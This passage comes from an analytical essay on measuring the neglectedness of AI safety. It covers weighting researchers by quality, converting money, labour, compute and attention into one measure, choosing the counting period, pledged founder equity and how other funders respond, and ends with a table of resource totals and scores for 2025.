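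The experts also disagreed more about some areas than others. Sixteen people rated work on detecting hidden capabilities, and their scores were close together. The seven ratings for the importance of feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out what parts of a neural network do, were among the most scattered in the survey. Yet the experts strongly agreed on the value of a closely related area, testing and applying interpretability methods. Interpretability was the largest safety subject at the main conferences, so its weight would matter a lot, but a single weight for the whole subject would hide this difference.

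Rating individual grants is no easier. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, had six researchers, including Leech, estimate the relative value of nine grants. They used two methods, one that compared pairs of grants and one that measured each grant against a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In many cases, the two methods gave 90% intervals that didn't overlap for the same researcher and grant. Several researchers put most of the value on one grant. One assigned 71% of the value to a $429,770 grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, though that grant made up only about a tenth of the money.

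The researchers mostly agreed after an hour of discussion. Sempere considers this a weak sign of accuracy, because social pressure could also have produced the agreement. The estimates also measured counterfactual value, so a grant counted for less if the project could have found money elsewhere. That is useful for a funder reviewing past decisions, but it is unsuitable for totaling resources, as is the counterfactual counting rule.

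A more recent test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), asked experienced researchers only to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Estimated human agreement was 77%, where guessing would give 50%, even though the researchers had discussed their disagreements and the 92 pairs used only judgements they felt strongly confident about. Setting a weight is harder, because it requires judging *how many times* better one project is. Using a language model wouldn't yet solve the problem, since Anthropic's Fable 5 scored only 60% on the test.

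### Nominal or weighted

The best argument for a nominal count is that other people can check it. A critic can use an institute's staff page to check a claim that it has 40 safety researchers, but can't similarly check that their average weight is 0.3. Anyone who wants a problem to look neglected can choose low weights for the people already working on it. Weights are also far less certain than headcounts. The headcounts for AI safety from 2023 to 2026 span 1.8 points, while relevance alone can span six points in the CAIS models.

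A nominal count treats a marginally relevant project as equal to a central one. It implicitly gives everything inside the boundary a weight of 1 and everything outside a weight of 0. If a university group studies partly relevant questions, a small change in the counting rule can determine whether all of its staff are counted or none. A weight of 0.2 would be a guess, but it would probably be more accurate than 0 or 1.

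The nominal count should come first for fields made up mostly of dedicated staff, because plausible weights rarely change their score by more than half a point. But a nominal count that includes all of academic computer science, or every engineer who works on product safeguards, is nearly meaningless without weights.

### Mistakes to avoid

The easiest mistake is to lower both the resource total and solvability because the existing work is poor. Suppose 1,000 people achieve as much as 100 standard researchers would. Weighting the total down to 100 correctly raises the neglectedness score by two points, because most of the good opportunities are still available. Taking two points off solvability, on the grounds that doubling a field of mostly poor work wouldn't achieve much, would cancel that correction. The deduction is wrong because, on the logarithmic model, going from 100 to 200 standard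 researchers solves the same share of the problem however many people it took to supply the first 100. The promise scores from the expert survey make this mistake easy because they include tractability. Using them as weights and then scoring solvability separately would count tractability twice.

People also tend to discount only other people's work. CAIS, which had run a prize competition on detecting trojans, judged trojans research ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness research. It may well have been right, but a group that specialises in robustness might have chosen a different number. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate areas they knew well. The answers were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether experts favoured their own fields. Scorers can reduce this bias by asking the same questions about the dedicated community as about outsiders, and by having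 researchers from each group rate the other's work.

As with related work, scorers have to treat every problem in a comparison the same way. If AI safety and another problem each have 1,100 FTEs with an average weight of 0.2, weighting only AI safety creates a 1.4-point gap between them even though their resources are equal.

### What to report when weights are disputed

A useful report states the standard and gives each group's nominal size, its low, central and high weights, and the reason for the discount. Readers can then substitute their own numbers. It makes sense to spend the most effort on the largest groups. Sempere estimated in 2022 that rating all the grants made in effective altruism would take about one person's full-time work each year, but for most small grants the result would hardly change the score.

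When nobody can agree on a weight, the scorer can work out how high it would have to be to change the decision:

> break-even weight = (total at which the decision changes − undisputed total) ÷ size of the disputed group

For example, suppose a field has 1,000 undisputed standard researchers and 20,000 people doing related work, and a donor would choose another problem if the score fell by one point. The score would fall that far if the total reached the equivalent of about 3,160 standard researchers, so the break-even weight for each person in the larger group is 2,160 ÷ 20,000, or about 0.11. The donor then only has to judge whether a typical person in that group contributes more or less than about a ninth of what a standard researcher does.

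## Converting money, labour, compute and attention into one measure

Quality weights measure different kinds of researcher in one unit, but a resource total also includes grants, computing power and sometimes public support. An exchange rate is the amount of one input, such as money, that counts as equal to a unit of another, such as a year of labour.

### The rates in the 80,000 Hours table

In the scoring table, $1 million a year, 10 full-time staff and 10,000 active supporters all score 10. This equates a staff-year with $100,000 and an active supporter with $100 a year, or about two hours of staff time.

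80,000 Hours' rule of using only the lowest-scoring column is a sensible shortcut when most of the money pays staff, since the two columns then describe the same resources.

The shortcut works less well when the columns contain separate resources. With two equal columns, it ignores half the total and gives a score 0.6 points too high. With three equal columns, the score is almost a full point too high. The shortcut also ignores the balance between inputs. A problem with $1 billion and 100 staff scores 4, and so does one with $1 billion and 10,000 staff, although a new researcher would probably be much more valuable to the first.

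A wrong exchange rate can also make the columns give different scores for the same problem. For AI safety in 2025, grants and government budgets of about $607 million score 4.4, while McAleese's 1,100 FTEs score 5.9. If a staff-year were worth $500,000 instead of $100,000, the FTEs would be worth $550 million and score 4.5, almost the same as the money.

### What a year of safety research costs

The table's $100,000 seems too low for experienced technical staff, since the Center for AI Safety assumed $500,000 a year for a talented research scientist. The lower figure is more plausible for a student or a junior policy analyst.

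AI tools have since become a large part of the cost. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000, which is more than the table's total for one person. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's figures cover everyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and a safety nonprofit may spend far less.

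Raising the rate from $100,000 to $500,000 lowers every headcount-based score by 1.4 points. The gap between two problems measured by headcount stays the same, but both look more crowded relative to a problem measured by its budget.

The grants and budgets that make up the $607 million of funding pay many of the people whose labour is valued at $550 million, so the close match between the two figures doesn't independently confirm either. Adding them would count many salaries twice, giving $1.16 billion and a score of 3.9. A scorer should convert only the labour that no counted budget pays for, such as volunteers, company staff and professors on university salaries. McAleese's list has 110 FTEs at AI companies, which would add $55 million at $500,000 each and leave the score at 4.4.

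Some people work for less than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a researcher earns $150,000 at a nonprofit but could earn $500,000 at a company. The grant total includes the $150,000, and the researcher is in effect donating the other $350,000. Whether to add that amount depends on how the scorer sets the exchange rate.

### Three ways to set a rate

**Market cost** is what an employer pays for an input, including overheads. It suits inputs that a funder can buy more of at roughly the same price, such as chips or accounting. It undervalues people who are hard to attract with a higher salary.

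**Replacement cost** is what a funder would pay to replace someone with an equally useful person, including the cost of the search, the training and the months when the job is vacant. This is a better measure for specialists, provided a comparable person exists and the funder can recognise one.

**Marginal product** is how much progress one more person adds, relative to one more dollar. This rate matters most to a donor, but estimating it requires a model of how people and money combine to produce progress.

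If funders could hire freely, the three methods would give the same result. Funders would keep hiring until another $500,000 spent on researchers did as much good as the same amount spent on anything else. A large gap between the methods suggests a shortage. For example, if a researcher costs $200,000 and achieves as much as $1 million of other spending, the field needs researchers more than money.

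A shortage of people raises the value of a staff-year, which lowers a field's neglectedness score for donors and raises it for job-seekers. Suppose a field has 1,000 staff and spends $100 million on things other than pay. If a staff-year is valued at $100,000, the field's resources total $200 million and it scores 5.4 for both. If a staff-year is valued at $1 million, the total is $1.1 billion. The score for a donor falls to 3.9 because each dollar is a smaller part of the total, while the score for a job-seeker rises to 5.9 because they join the equivalent of 1,100 staff instead of 2,000.

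### What organisations say a hire is worth

Surveys of leaders in effective altruism have tried to measure the value of labour in money directly. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (80000_Hours, 2018) reports that the median leader in the 2017 and 2018 surveys would have given up several hundred thousand dollars of donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one.

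80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* gives the exact question from 2018. Leaders had to say how much money they would need immediately to be indifferent to a typical recent hire stopping work, for them or anyone else, for three years. Answers of $300,000 for a junior employee and $3 million for a senior one would imply $100,000 and $1 million a year. The organisation would presumably also stop paying the salary, so these amounts come on top of it.

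Critics asked why organisations that valued staff so highly were hiring so slowly. The organisations had hired roughly 30 to 50 people over the previous year. Several things might also explain the high survey answers. People in the same role can differ greatly in productivity, so a good hire may be hard to replace. Keeping someone also avoids another hiring round. And an organisation may find it easy to raise money, in which case a high answer partly means that it has little use for extra donations.

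The survey answers are also about people the organisation has already found and trained. If managers hire until further hiring is no longer worth their time, the next applicant may add almost nothing beyond the time and money spent on finding and training them, even if the last hire proved very valuable. The survey figures are therefore more useful for counting existing staff than for deciding whether to apply for a job.

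These surveys predate most of the growth in AI safety, and they covered effective altruism organisations in general. Leaders asked about the value of another hire in 2024 had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and several said more time might have changed their answers. The results are reasonable evidence that senior staff can be worth several times their salaries, but they are too imprecise to use as an exchange rate.

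### When people and compute need each other

Adding converted inputs assumes that one can replace another, but AI research needs both researchers and chips to test their ideas on. Compute is also too large an item to leave out, since Anthropic alone spends billions of dollars on it each quarter.

Ryan Greenblatt suggested a formula for combining labour and compute in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about one of Anthropic's AI models:

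> software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula is another Cobb–Douglas function, so 1% more labour speeds up progress by about 0.55%, and 1% more compute by about 0.45%. It describes the current pace of research and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and $500 million of compute a year. Ten more researchers are 1% more labour, and $5 million is 1% more compute. One extra researcher is therefore worth:

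> (0.55 ÷ 0.45) × ($500 million ÷ 1,000) = $611,000 of compute

Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents and considers two quite different pairs somewhat plausible.

| Labour exponent | Compute exponent | Compute equal to one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | $1.17 million |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | $611,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | $214,000 |

The rate also changes with the mix of inputs. If the field's compute doubled to $1 billion, an extra researcher would be worth $1.22 million, because each researcher would have twice as much compute to use.

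Simple addition doesn't capture this. Suppose researchers cost $500,000 each and the field above moves $450 million from compute to hiring, leaving it with 1,900 researchers and only $50 million of compute. It still spends $1 billion and its score is still 4.0, but by Greenblatt's formula it makes progress half as fast. Another dollar of compute would achieve five times as much as before, so the field is less crowded for someone who can supply chips.

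In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) applied the formula to both human and AI labour. METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argued that a company with faster researchers would buy more compute to keep up with them, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. Crediting all the progress to one input overstates that input's value.

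The $611,000 figure probably overstates the value of a new hire. Greenblatt uses "labour" to mean the speed at which existing staff work, and he thinks adding people is much less useful than making the same people faster. If doubling the staff achieved only as much as making everyone 50% faster, the value of an extra researcher would fall to about $360,000.

Greenblatt's formula may also be wrong about large changes. It implies that unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an alternative, the constant elasticity of substitution function, in which a lack of compute eventually stops extra labour from helping. With one plausible setting, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast. The two formulas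 give similar results for ordinary changes. If compute per researcher doubled, a researcher would be worth 2.3 times as much compute under the alternative and twice as much under Greenblatt's formula.

A more basic problem is that Greenblatt chose his exponents for AI research in general, which may need much more compute than safety research does. His formula predicts no progress without compute, yet people can write a safety proof or draft a law with an ordinary laptop. A field full of such work should have a labour exponent close to 1.

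Budgets give a rough estimate of the exponents for safety. An organisation that can freely choose between staff and compute should spend on them in proportion to their exponents. If it spends $8 million on 20 researchers and $1 million on compute, the implied exponents are about 0.89 and 0.11. An extra researcher is then worth $400,000 of compute, which is also what a researcher costs. Market cost is therefore a good enough measure for such an organisation, and the formula is useful mainly for organisations that can't get the people or chips they want.

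### Where safety compute comes from

The price of a chip doesn't measure what society gives up when a company uses the chip for safety research. Gan's model compares taking this compute from customers with taking it from capability research, and measures both by the services that customers lose. It covers the 18 months between when AI can automate coding and when AI outperforms top experts.

The comparison starts with 50% of compute going to capability research, about 15% to safety and 35% to customers. Moving one more percentage point into safety has these effects:

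| Source of the compute | Services lost, as a share of the 18-month total | Risk reduction per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.3% | 1 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use the chips it frees | 2.1% | 0.7 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 1.2% | 1.3 |

Taking compute from capability research delays both better models and the date when the research ends and its chips become available to customers. The second delay is expensive only if customers can use the chips. In Gan's example, taking compute from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because slower research also gives safety work more time.

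Taking compute from customers is cheaper than taking it from capability research only if customers' share of compute after the 18 months is above 63.5%. Which source is cheaper also depends on the starting allocation. One AI company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. Gan calculates that for such a company, capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could use all the chips it frees.

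The cost also rises as a company takes more from the same source. Gan assumes that customers use their compute for the most valuable tasks first, so each further cut removes a more valuable task.

The model has no prices, so it can't give a rate for converting resources into dollars. It is more useful for deciding where additional compute should come from than for counting what safety researchers already have. A hundred chips allow the same experiments whichever department had them before, so the resource total should count them at the same market cost.

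### AI agents as labour

An AI agent that runs safety experiments can be counted in the total as a running cost or as labour, but not both. A company's compute bill normally includes the chips that run its agents, so adding the agents' labour to that bill would count the agents twice.

In addition to the cost per researcher, OpenAI reported that by mid-August agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how long the agents ran, not how much a human would have achieved in that time. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to the figure.

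A speed-up is a better measure of useful labour. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covered only one task. The gain over working without AI was probably larger, because the comparison was with an older model.

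The choice of measure makes a noticeable difference. Suppose 100 safety researchers cost $500,000 each and use agents as much as OpenAI's researchers do.

| How the agents enter the total | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $50 million | 6.6 |
| Cost of running them | $73.5 million | 6.3 |
| Labour, from a 1.8-times speed-up | $90 million | 6.1 |
| Labour, from 3.1 agent-days per human day | $205 million | 5.4 |
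| Running cost and 3.1 agent-days | $228.5 million | 5.3 |

The running cost in the table is a minimum. At the median user's $600 a day, 100 people would spend only $15 million a year, but a few heavy users account for much of the spending. If the top ten people use $7,000 a day and the next forty use $600, their usage alone costs $23.5 million a year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's top researchers have since reached $23,000 a day.

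These costs also go out of date quickly. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values the usage at the prices outside customers pay. Three more months of growth at that rate would multiply usage by eight, so estimating the following year's cost from one month's bill could badly understate it.

Productivity claims need the same care. Anthropic reported that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive, but Redwood Research objected in a post that the company didn't explain what this meant. Greenblatt guessed that AI helped as much as making everyone work 1.55 times as fast. For 1,000 researchers, the first figure would add the equivalent of 3,000 people and the second 550. By his formula, the pace of research would increase less than labour does, by 115% in the first case and 27% in the second, because the company's compute would stay the same.

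Running cost is the better choice for a total in dollars, since a company can read it from its bills, but the same work counts for less as models become cheaper. A scorer who wants to estimate progress should instead count the agents' work as labour, based on a measured speed-up, and subtract their running costs from compute.

### Public and political attention

Attention can help solve a problem even when nobody pays for it. Voters write to their representatives, journalists investigate companies, and legislators spend time on one bill that they could have spent on another. There is no established rate for converting any of these into money.

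The 80,000 Hours table proposes a rate of $100 per active supporter, but the organisation doesn't explain how it chose the amount or define an active supporter. Suppose 100 million people tell a pollster that they worry about AI, but only one in a thousand has acted on that worry. Counting everyone who worries gives a score of 2, equivalent to $10 billion a year, while counting only those who acted gives a score of 8, equivalent to $10 million. Under the lowest-score rule, the score of 2 would override the scores for all the grants and staff in the field.

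A scorer could price media coverage at the cost of advertising of the same length, but an article may mock the problem or concern a different AI risk. A scorer can also easily count the hours of committee hearings and estimate their staff costs, but the scarce resource is a place on the legislature's agenda, which donors can't simply buy.

Some attention also results from money already in the total. If a foundation pays $2 million for a campaign that recruits 20,000 supporters, those supporters are worth another $2 million at the table's rate. Adding both figures would count the campaign twice. The supporters should count separately only for what they go on to contribute.

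Attention may not have diminishing returns. Ten more votes do little for a bill that is far from a majority but could pass one that is close. Public concern can also make other work more productive, for example by making officials willing to meet a policy researcher. Both effects fit better in the estimate of solvability than in a total expressed in money.

A scorer can still count the time and donations that supporters give. If 10,000 people each spend an hour writing to their representatives, they contribute 10,000 hours, or about five staff-years, worth $500,000 at $100,000 per staff-year. That is half of what the table would assign to 10,000 active supporters. The scorer can list opinion polls, news coverage and hearings alongside the total in their own units.

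## Choosing the period: past, present or expected future resources

The 80,000 Hours table counts one year's resources, but a scorer could instead add up everything people have already spent on a problem, or everything they are likely to spend before it is settled. AI safety, for example, would be settled once someone found a reliable way to prevent a catastrophe, or once a catastrophe happened.

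### Three totals for three questions

One year's spending shows how much competition there is for that year's opportunities. This measure suits problems that need the same work every year. A grant made in 2027 can't save a child who dies of malaria in 2026, so future malaria budgets don't make medicine less valuable in 2026.

The total of past work shows how many opportunities people have permanently used up. This measure suits research, because nobody needs to make the same discovery twice. Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns is about this kind of total.

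Annual spending is a good substitute for total spending to date only if the ratio between them is similar for every problem, and it often isn't. If a field's spending has always grown by 50% a year, its total is three times this year's spending. If its spending has been constant for 50 years, its total is 50 times its annual budget. Two such fields that each now receive $500 million a year would both score 4.6 on annual spending, but their totals would be $1.5 billion and $25 billion, so their scores based on total spending would differ by 2.4 points. The difference is smaller if old work goes out of date, as a safety test of a 2023 model largely has. If past work lost a tenth of its value each year, the difference would be 1.2 points.

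The expected total adds a forecast of future spending to past work. It estimates how much other people will do about the problem whether or not the donor helps, and it matters most for dangers that are still years away.

### When harm and spending cover different periods

Longtermists, who think improving the long-run future should be a leading moral priority, often describe a danger over a century but count only the money going to it now. Suppose one problem will do all its harm this year, another will do the same harm at some point in the next hundred years, and each receives $500 million a year. Their scores based on annual spending are equal, but at that rate people will spend $50 billion on the slower problem over the century. Ignoring this future spending makes the slower problem look better by four points.

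Counting only present resources can make a future problem look more neglected than it is. For example, Nadja's parents can pay for her university education or for that of a distant descendant. They care about both equally and are certain that the descendant will exist. Nadja already gets plenty of support and the descendant gets none, so if they count only present support, they will conclude that the descendant is more neglected and should get the money, even though the descendant's own parents will probably pay. Nadja's parents have a good reason to help the descendant only if the help has to come early, for example because a problem will be impossible to fix by the time the descendant's parents are born.

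Counting only present-day resources always makes long-term problems look more neglected than they are, because it leaves out future work. One objection is that present-day figures are only meant to give a rough idea of how little people are doing for the long term. A rough figure would be fine if its errors went in both directions, but this error goes in only one. Whether future people matter as much as present ones affects the scale of a problem, but it doesn't change how much work later generations will do.

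The simplest correction is to measure harm and spending over the same period. This works well when both are steady, but less well for AI, where the risk in any one year may be small and the risk over several decades large. A scorer can also estimate other people's future work separately. Suppose a system for deflecting asteroids would stop 80% of dangerous impacts this century, and there is a 75% chance that some government will build an equally good one in time anyway. The system can be expected to prevent an additional 20% of the impacts (80% × 25%). Most people would find the 80% and the 75% easier to estimate than the 20%.

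### A field that grows by half each year

Suppose a field receives $500 million this year, about what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. If its funding grows by 50% a year, it will receive $750 million, $1.13 billion, $1.69 billion and $2.53 billion in the next four years. The five-year total is about $6.6 billion, compared with $2.5 billion if funding stays flat. The field's neglectedness score is 3.8 when calculated from the five-year average of $1.3 billion a year, and 4.6 when calculated from this year's funding alone.

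The effect on the value of a dollar given today depends on when the danger arrives. Suppose returns are logarithmic in the cumulative total, the field has already had $1 billion of lasting work, and only work finished before the danger arrives can help. The table compares the value of a dollar given at the start with its value if funding stayed flat.

| Annual growth | Five-year total | Value if the danger comes after year five | Value if it is equally likely to come at the end of any of the five years |
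|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.5 billion | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | $3.7 billion | 74% | 91% |
| 50% | $6.6 billion | 46% | 79% |
| 100% | $15.5 billion | 21% | 67% |

If the danger is certain to come after year five, later funding cuts the value of today's dollar by more than half at 50% growth. When the donor gives then makes no difference, because a dollar given in year five adds just as much to the final total. If the danger could come earlier, today's dollar keeps most of its value because it can help while the field is still small. At 50% growth, it is worth 13 times as much as a dollar given in year five.

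A forecast of rapid growth in resources lowers the value of a dollar given today, but it is also a reason to give sooner. Work that later researchers must build on is also worth funding early. If AI agents did much of the later research, the forecast would have to be even higher.

80,000 Hours says it has no general way to deal with the fact that some problems will receive much more future effort than others. It suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now, and avoiding "extremely low neglectedness scores". Avoiding very low scores makes sense for a crowded problem that may lose its funding, but for a small field that may soon grow, the scorer should avoid extremely *high* scores instead.

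Even a perfect forecast of total resources would not give the value of an additional dollar. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) distinguishes three meanings of "neglected". A cause may be neglected because more resources would lead to more promising interventions, because the donor cares about it much more than society does, or because few people and dollars currently go to it. Only the first is close to an estimate of expected value. Oesterheld expects that most people use the other two because they are easier to measure. He argues that translating them into the first is difficult because returns can diminish on different scales and along differently shaped curves.

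The funding level at which returns start to diminish noticeably can matter as much as the forecast. Leaving past work aside, suppose returns barely diminish until a field has received around $10 billion, so that the value of a dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ ($10 billion + total). Growth from $2.5 billion to $6.6 billion then reduces the value of a dollar by 25%, compared with 62% on a purely logarithmic curve.

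### Pledged fortunes

The largest sums in any forecast for AI safety come from shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledges at $79.4 billion in October, using the price from the latest private funding round. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which raised the value to $112 billion. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, so each $10 change in the price changes the value of the pledges by about $13.5 billion, many times what the field receives in a year.

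Nobody can force the founders to honour their pledges. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients undecided. The historian Benjamin Soskis says in ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he thinks the sense of peril around AI should make these donors act faster.

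The founders may have to wait up to a year after the November offering to sell all their shares, though they may be able to sell some after about six months. They could then put the money into private foundations or donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for later gifts to charity. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so a founder could keep the promise years before researchers received any money.

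It is also unclear how much would go to AI safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the pledge in an essay on AI's risks, but he linked it to concern about extreme concentration of wealth. The company's own recent giving has mostly gone to other causes. Canelakes lists $200 million for work on AI's effects on employment, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, $50 million for Bay Area charities, and $40 million for Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. Only the last, 9% of the $440 million total, clearly counts as work to prevent an AI catastrophe. The founders may give their own money quite differently.

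A scorer can turn a pledge into an expected annual sum:

> expected money per year = pledge × share paid × share for AI safety ÷ years over which recipients spend it

The inputs below are assumptions chosen to show how wide the range is. The last row adds each result to the stricter $1.1 billion estimate of grants for 2026.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the $112 billion paid | 25% | 50% | 80% |
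| Share for AI safety | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Years | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Money per year | $19 million | $280 million | $2.7 billion |
| Fall in the score | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

A pledge of $112 billion could therefore be almost irrelevant or could more than triple the field's philanthropic funding. Timing also matters, because if AI safety is settled within five years, only a quarter of the money in the middle case will arrive in time, even if the founders start paying immediately.

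Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is more certain, because the company has already transferred 846.8 million shares to it, worth about $74 billion in late November. But the fund has no timetable for giving the shares away, and it may pay particular groups of people directly instead of funding research.

The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and granted about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It granted about $1 for every $4,000 it held. In 2024, it granted $7.6 million, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

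The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since grown quickly. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported in December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million. This is much better evidence than a pledge, and it fits the goal the foundation's chair set in March of at least $1 billion within a year. According to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, that sum covers medical research, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience. AI model safety is only one of the four areas within AI resilience.

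The foundation has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience "in the years ahead" (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). If half went to resilience and a quarter of that half to model safety, the field would get about $3.1 billion, or $310 million a year over ten years. Having few staff may limit how fast the foundation can spend for now. In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation described its team as still small and was hiring for more than 20 roles, including someone to build its grantmaking systems.

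### How other funders respond

A new dollar can crowd out other giving, meaning that other people give less because of it, or crowd in other giving, meaning that they give more. If each extra dollar changes other people's giving to the problem by r dollars, total resources rise by 1 + r dollars, and the neglectedness score should change by 2 log10(1 + r).

Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a safety institute, and a large foundation that had planned to fill the institute's budget gap then gives it $80,000 less. If the foundation spends the $80,000 on another safety group, the field still gains $100,000 and r is zero, but the donor has in effect funded the foundation's next choice. If the foundation spends it on malaria, r is −0.8 and the score should be 1.4 points lower for that donor, although the $80,000 still does some good.

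Matching schemes aim for the opposite effect. Anthropic gives three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge to charity, and one for every share that newer staff pledge. At the three-for-one rate, if none of the matching shares would otherwise have gone to the same cause, r is 3 and the score rises by 1.2 points. If the company would have donated them to that cause anyway, r is zero. Early grants can also attract later money by building organisations that other donors are willing to fund. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". If he is right, a grant that trains managers now could make later donations more useful.

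Expected money can also crowd out actual donations. If donors leave AI safety because they assume the Anthropic founders will pay for it, and the founders then choose other causes, the field ends up with less than if nobody had made a pledge. A forecast should count these reactions only once, so someone who has already reduced the expected total to allow for departing donors should not also apply a negative r for the same departures.

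Other funders' choices also affect how much a donor can infer from a low resource total. Suppose these funders share the donor's values, know the facts and always fund the best remaining opportunity. Suppose also that one problem yields ten times as much good as another for each doubling of resources. The funders will keep giving to the first problem until it has ten times as much money, say $1 billion against $100 million, and an extra dollar does equal good on both. The problem with less funding then scores two points higher for neglectedness but two points lower on the other factors, so its low budget is no reason to prefer it.

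The three-factor formula still gives the right answer here if the donor knows the scale and solvability of both problems. It misleads when other funders know something the donor doesn't. A donor who thinks the two problems are equally large and solvable will conclude that the one with less funding is ten times better, when the difference in funding is a sign that the donor's estimates of scale or solvability are wrong.

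A low total is more informative when the donor can explain it by something other than poor prospects. The clearest such explanation is a difference in values, which corresponds to Oesterheld's second meaning of neglectedness. If society funds each problem until an extra dollar does equal good by society's values, someone who cares about one problem ten times as much as society does should expect a dollar there to do ten times as much good by their own values as a dollar elsewhere. 80,000 Hours uses this argument for future generations, whose interests it thinks society greatly undervalues.

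Neglectedness is a weak guide for choosing between causes that a single careful foundation already compares, as Coefficient Giving does with AI safety and biosecurity. It is a better guide for comparing either of them with problems whose budgets depend mostly on voters or customers, because those budgets reflect much more than how much good the next dollar would do.

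## How much the AI safety score moves with each counting choice

The published totals for AI safety give neglectedness scores from 8.1 to 3.5. The first four rows of this table show the main totals. The remaining rows build a fuller total for 2025 by adding one kind of resource at a time.

| Count | Resource total | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, 2017 | $9 million | 8.1 | Expected |
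| Staff, 2025 | 1,100 FTEs | 5.9 | Measured, with a guess for each organisation |
| Philanthropy, 2025 | $566 million | 4.5 | Mostly measured |
| Philanthropy, 2026 | $1,852 million | 3.5 | Mostly expected |
| Philanthropy, 2025, without overlaps and other causes | $508 million | 4.6 | Mostly measured |
| + British and American government institutes | $607 million | 4.4 | Measured budgets |
| + Anthropic's safety compute | $853 million | 4.1 | Assumed |
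| + safety staff at AI companies | $908 million | 4.1 | Assumed |
| + related academic research, discounted by 80% | $994 million | 4.0 | Assumed |

An assumed row depends on at least one number that nobody has measured. The three assumed rows make up 39% of the final total, but they lower the score by only 0.4 points.

The compute row uses Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending, which puts R&D compute at $4.1 billion and the cost of running models for customers at $2.7 billion. If the 6% safety share that 凤凰网 reported for one week in July 2026 also held in 2025, safety research used $246 million of the R&D compute.

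Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative" because they rely on press reports of the company's projections. Later accounts fit them fairly well. Sacra, an investment research site, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for the year would leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter. Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

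The last two rows value each researcher at $500,000 a year. The company row covers 110 FTEs, and the academic row covers 859 people, counted as 172 dedicated researchers.

### Why staff and money give different scores

AI safety scores 5.9 using the 2025 staff count and 4.4 using the $607 million of grants and government budgets. The scores differ because the scoring table's rate of $100,000 per staff-year is far below what the field spends per person.

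Grants and government money don't fund the 110 FTEs at AI companies, so dividing the $607 million among the other 990 gives about $613,000 each. That is far more than most of them earn, because the money also pays for compute, offices and fellowships, and some of it is for later years. Even if the headcount missed half the field and the true total were 2,200, there would be about $290,000 for each FTE outside the companies, still nearly three times the table's rate.

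80,000 Hours would use the lower score, 4.4, which suits a donor. Someone deciding whether to take a job in the field would also want to know the headcount.

### A range for 2026

The 2026 total depends more on forecasts and assumptions, so it needs a range. The first step is to choose a low, central and high value for each component:

- **Philanthropy.** The central value spreads Coefficient Giving's awards over three years and leaves out the OpenAI Foundation. The low value also drops Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, whose figures are targets or upper limits. The high value is everything funders are expected to give.
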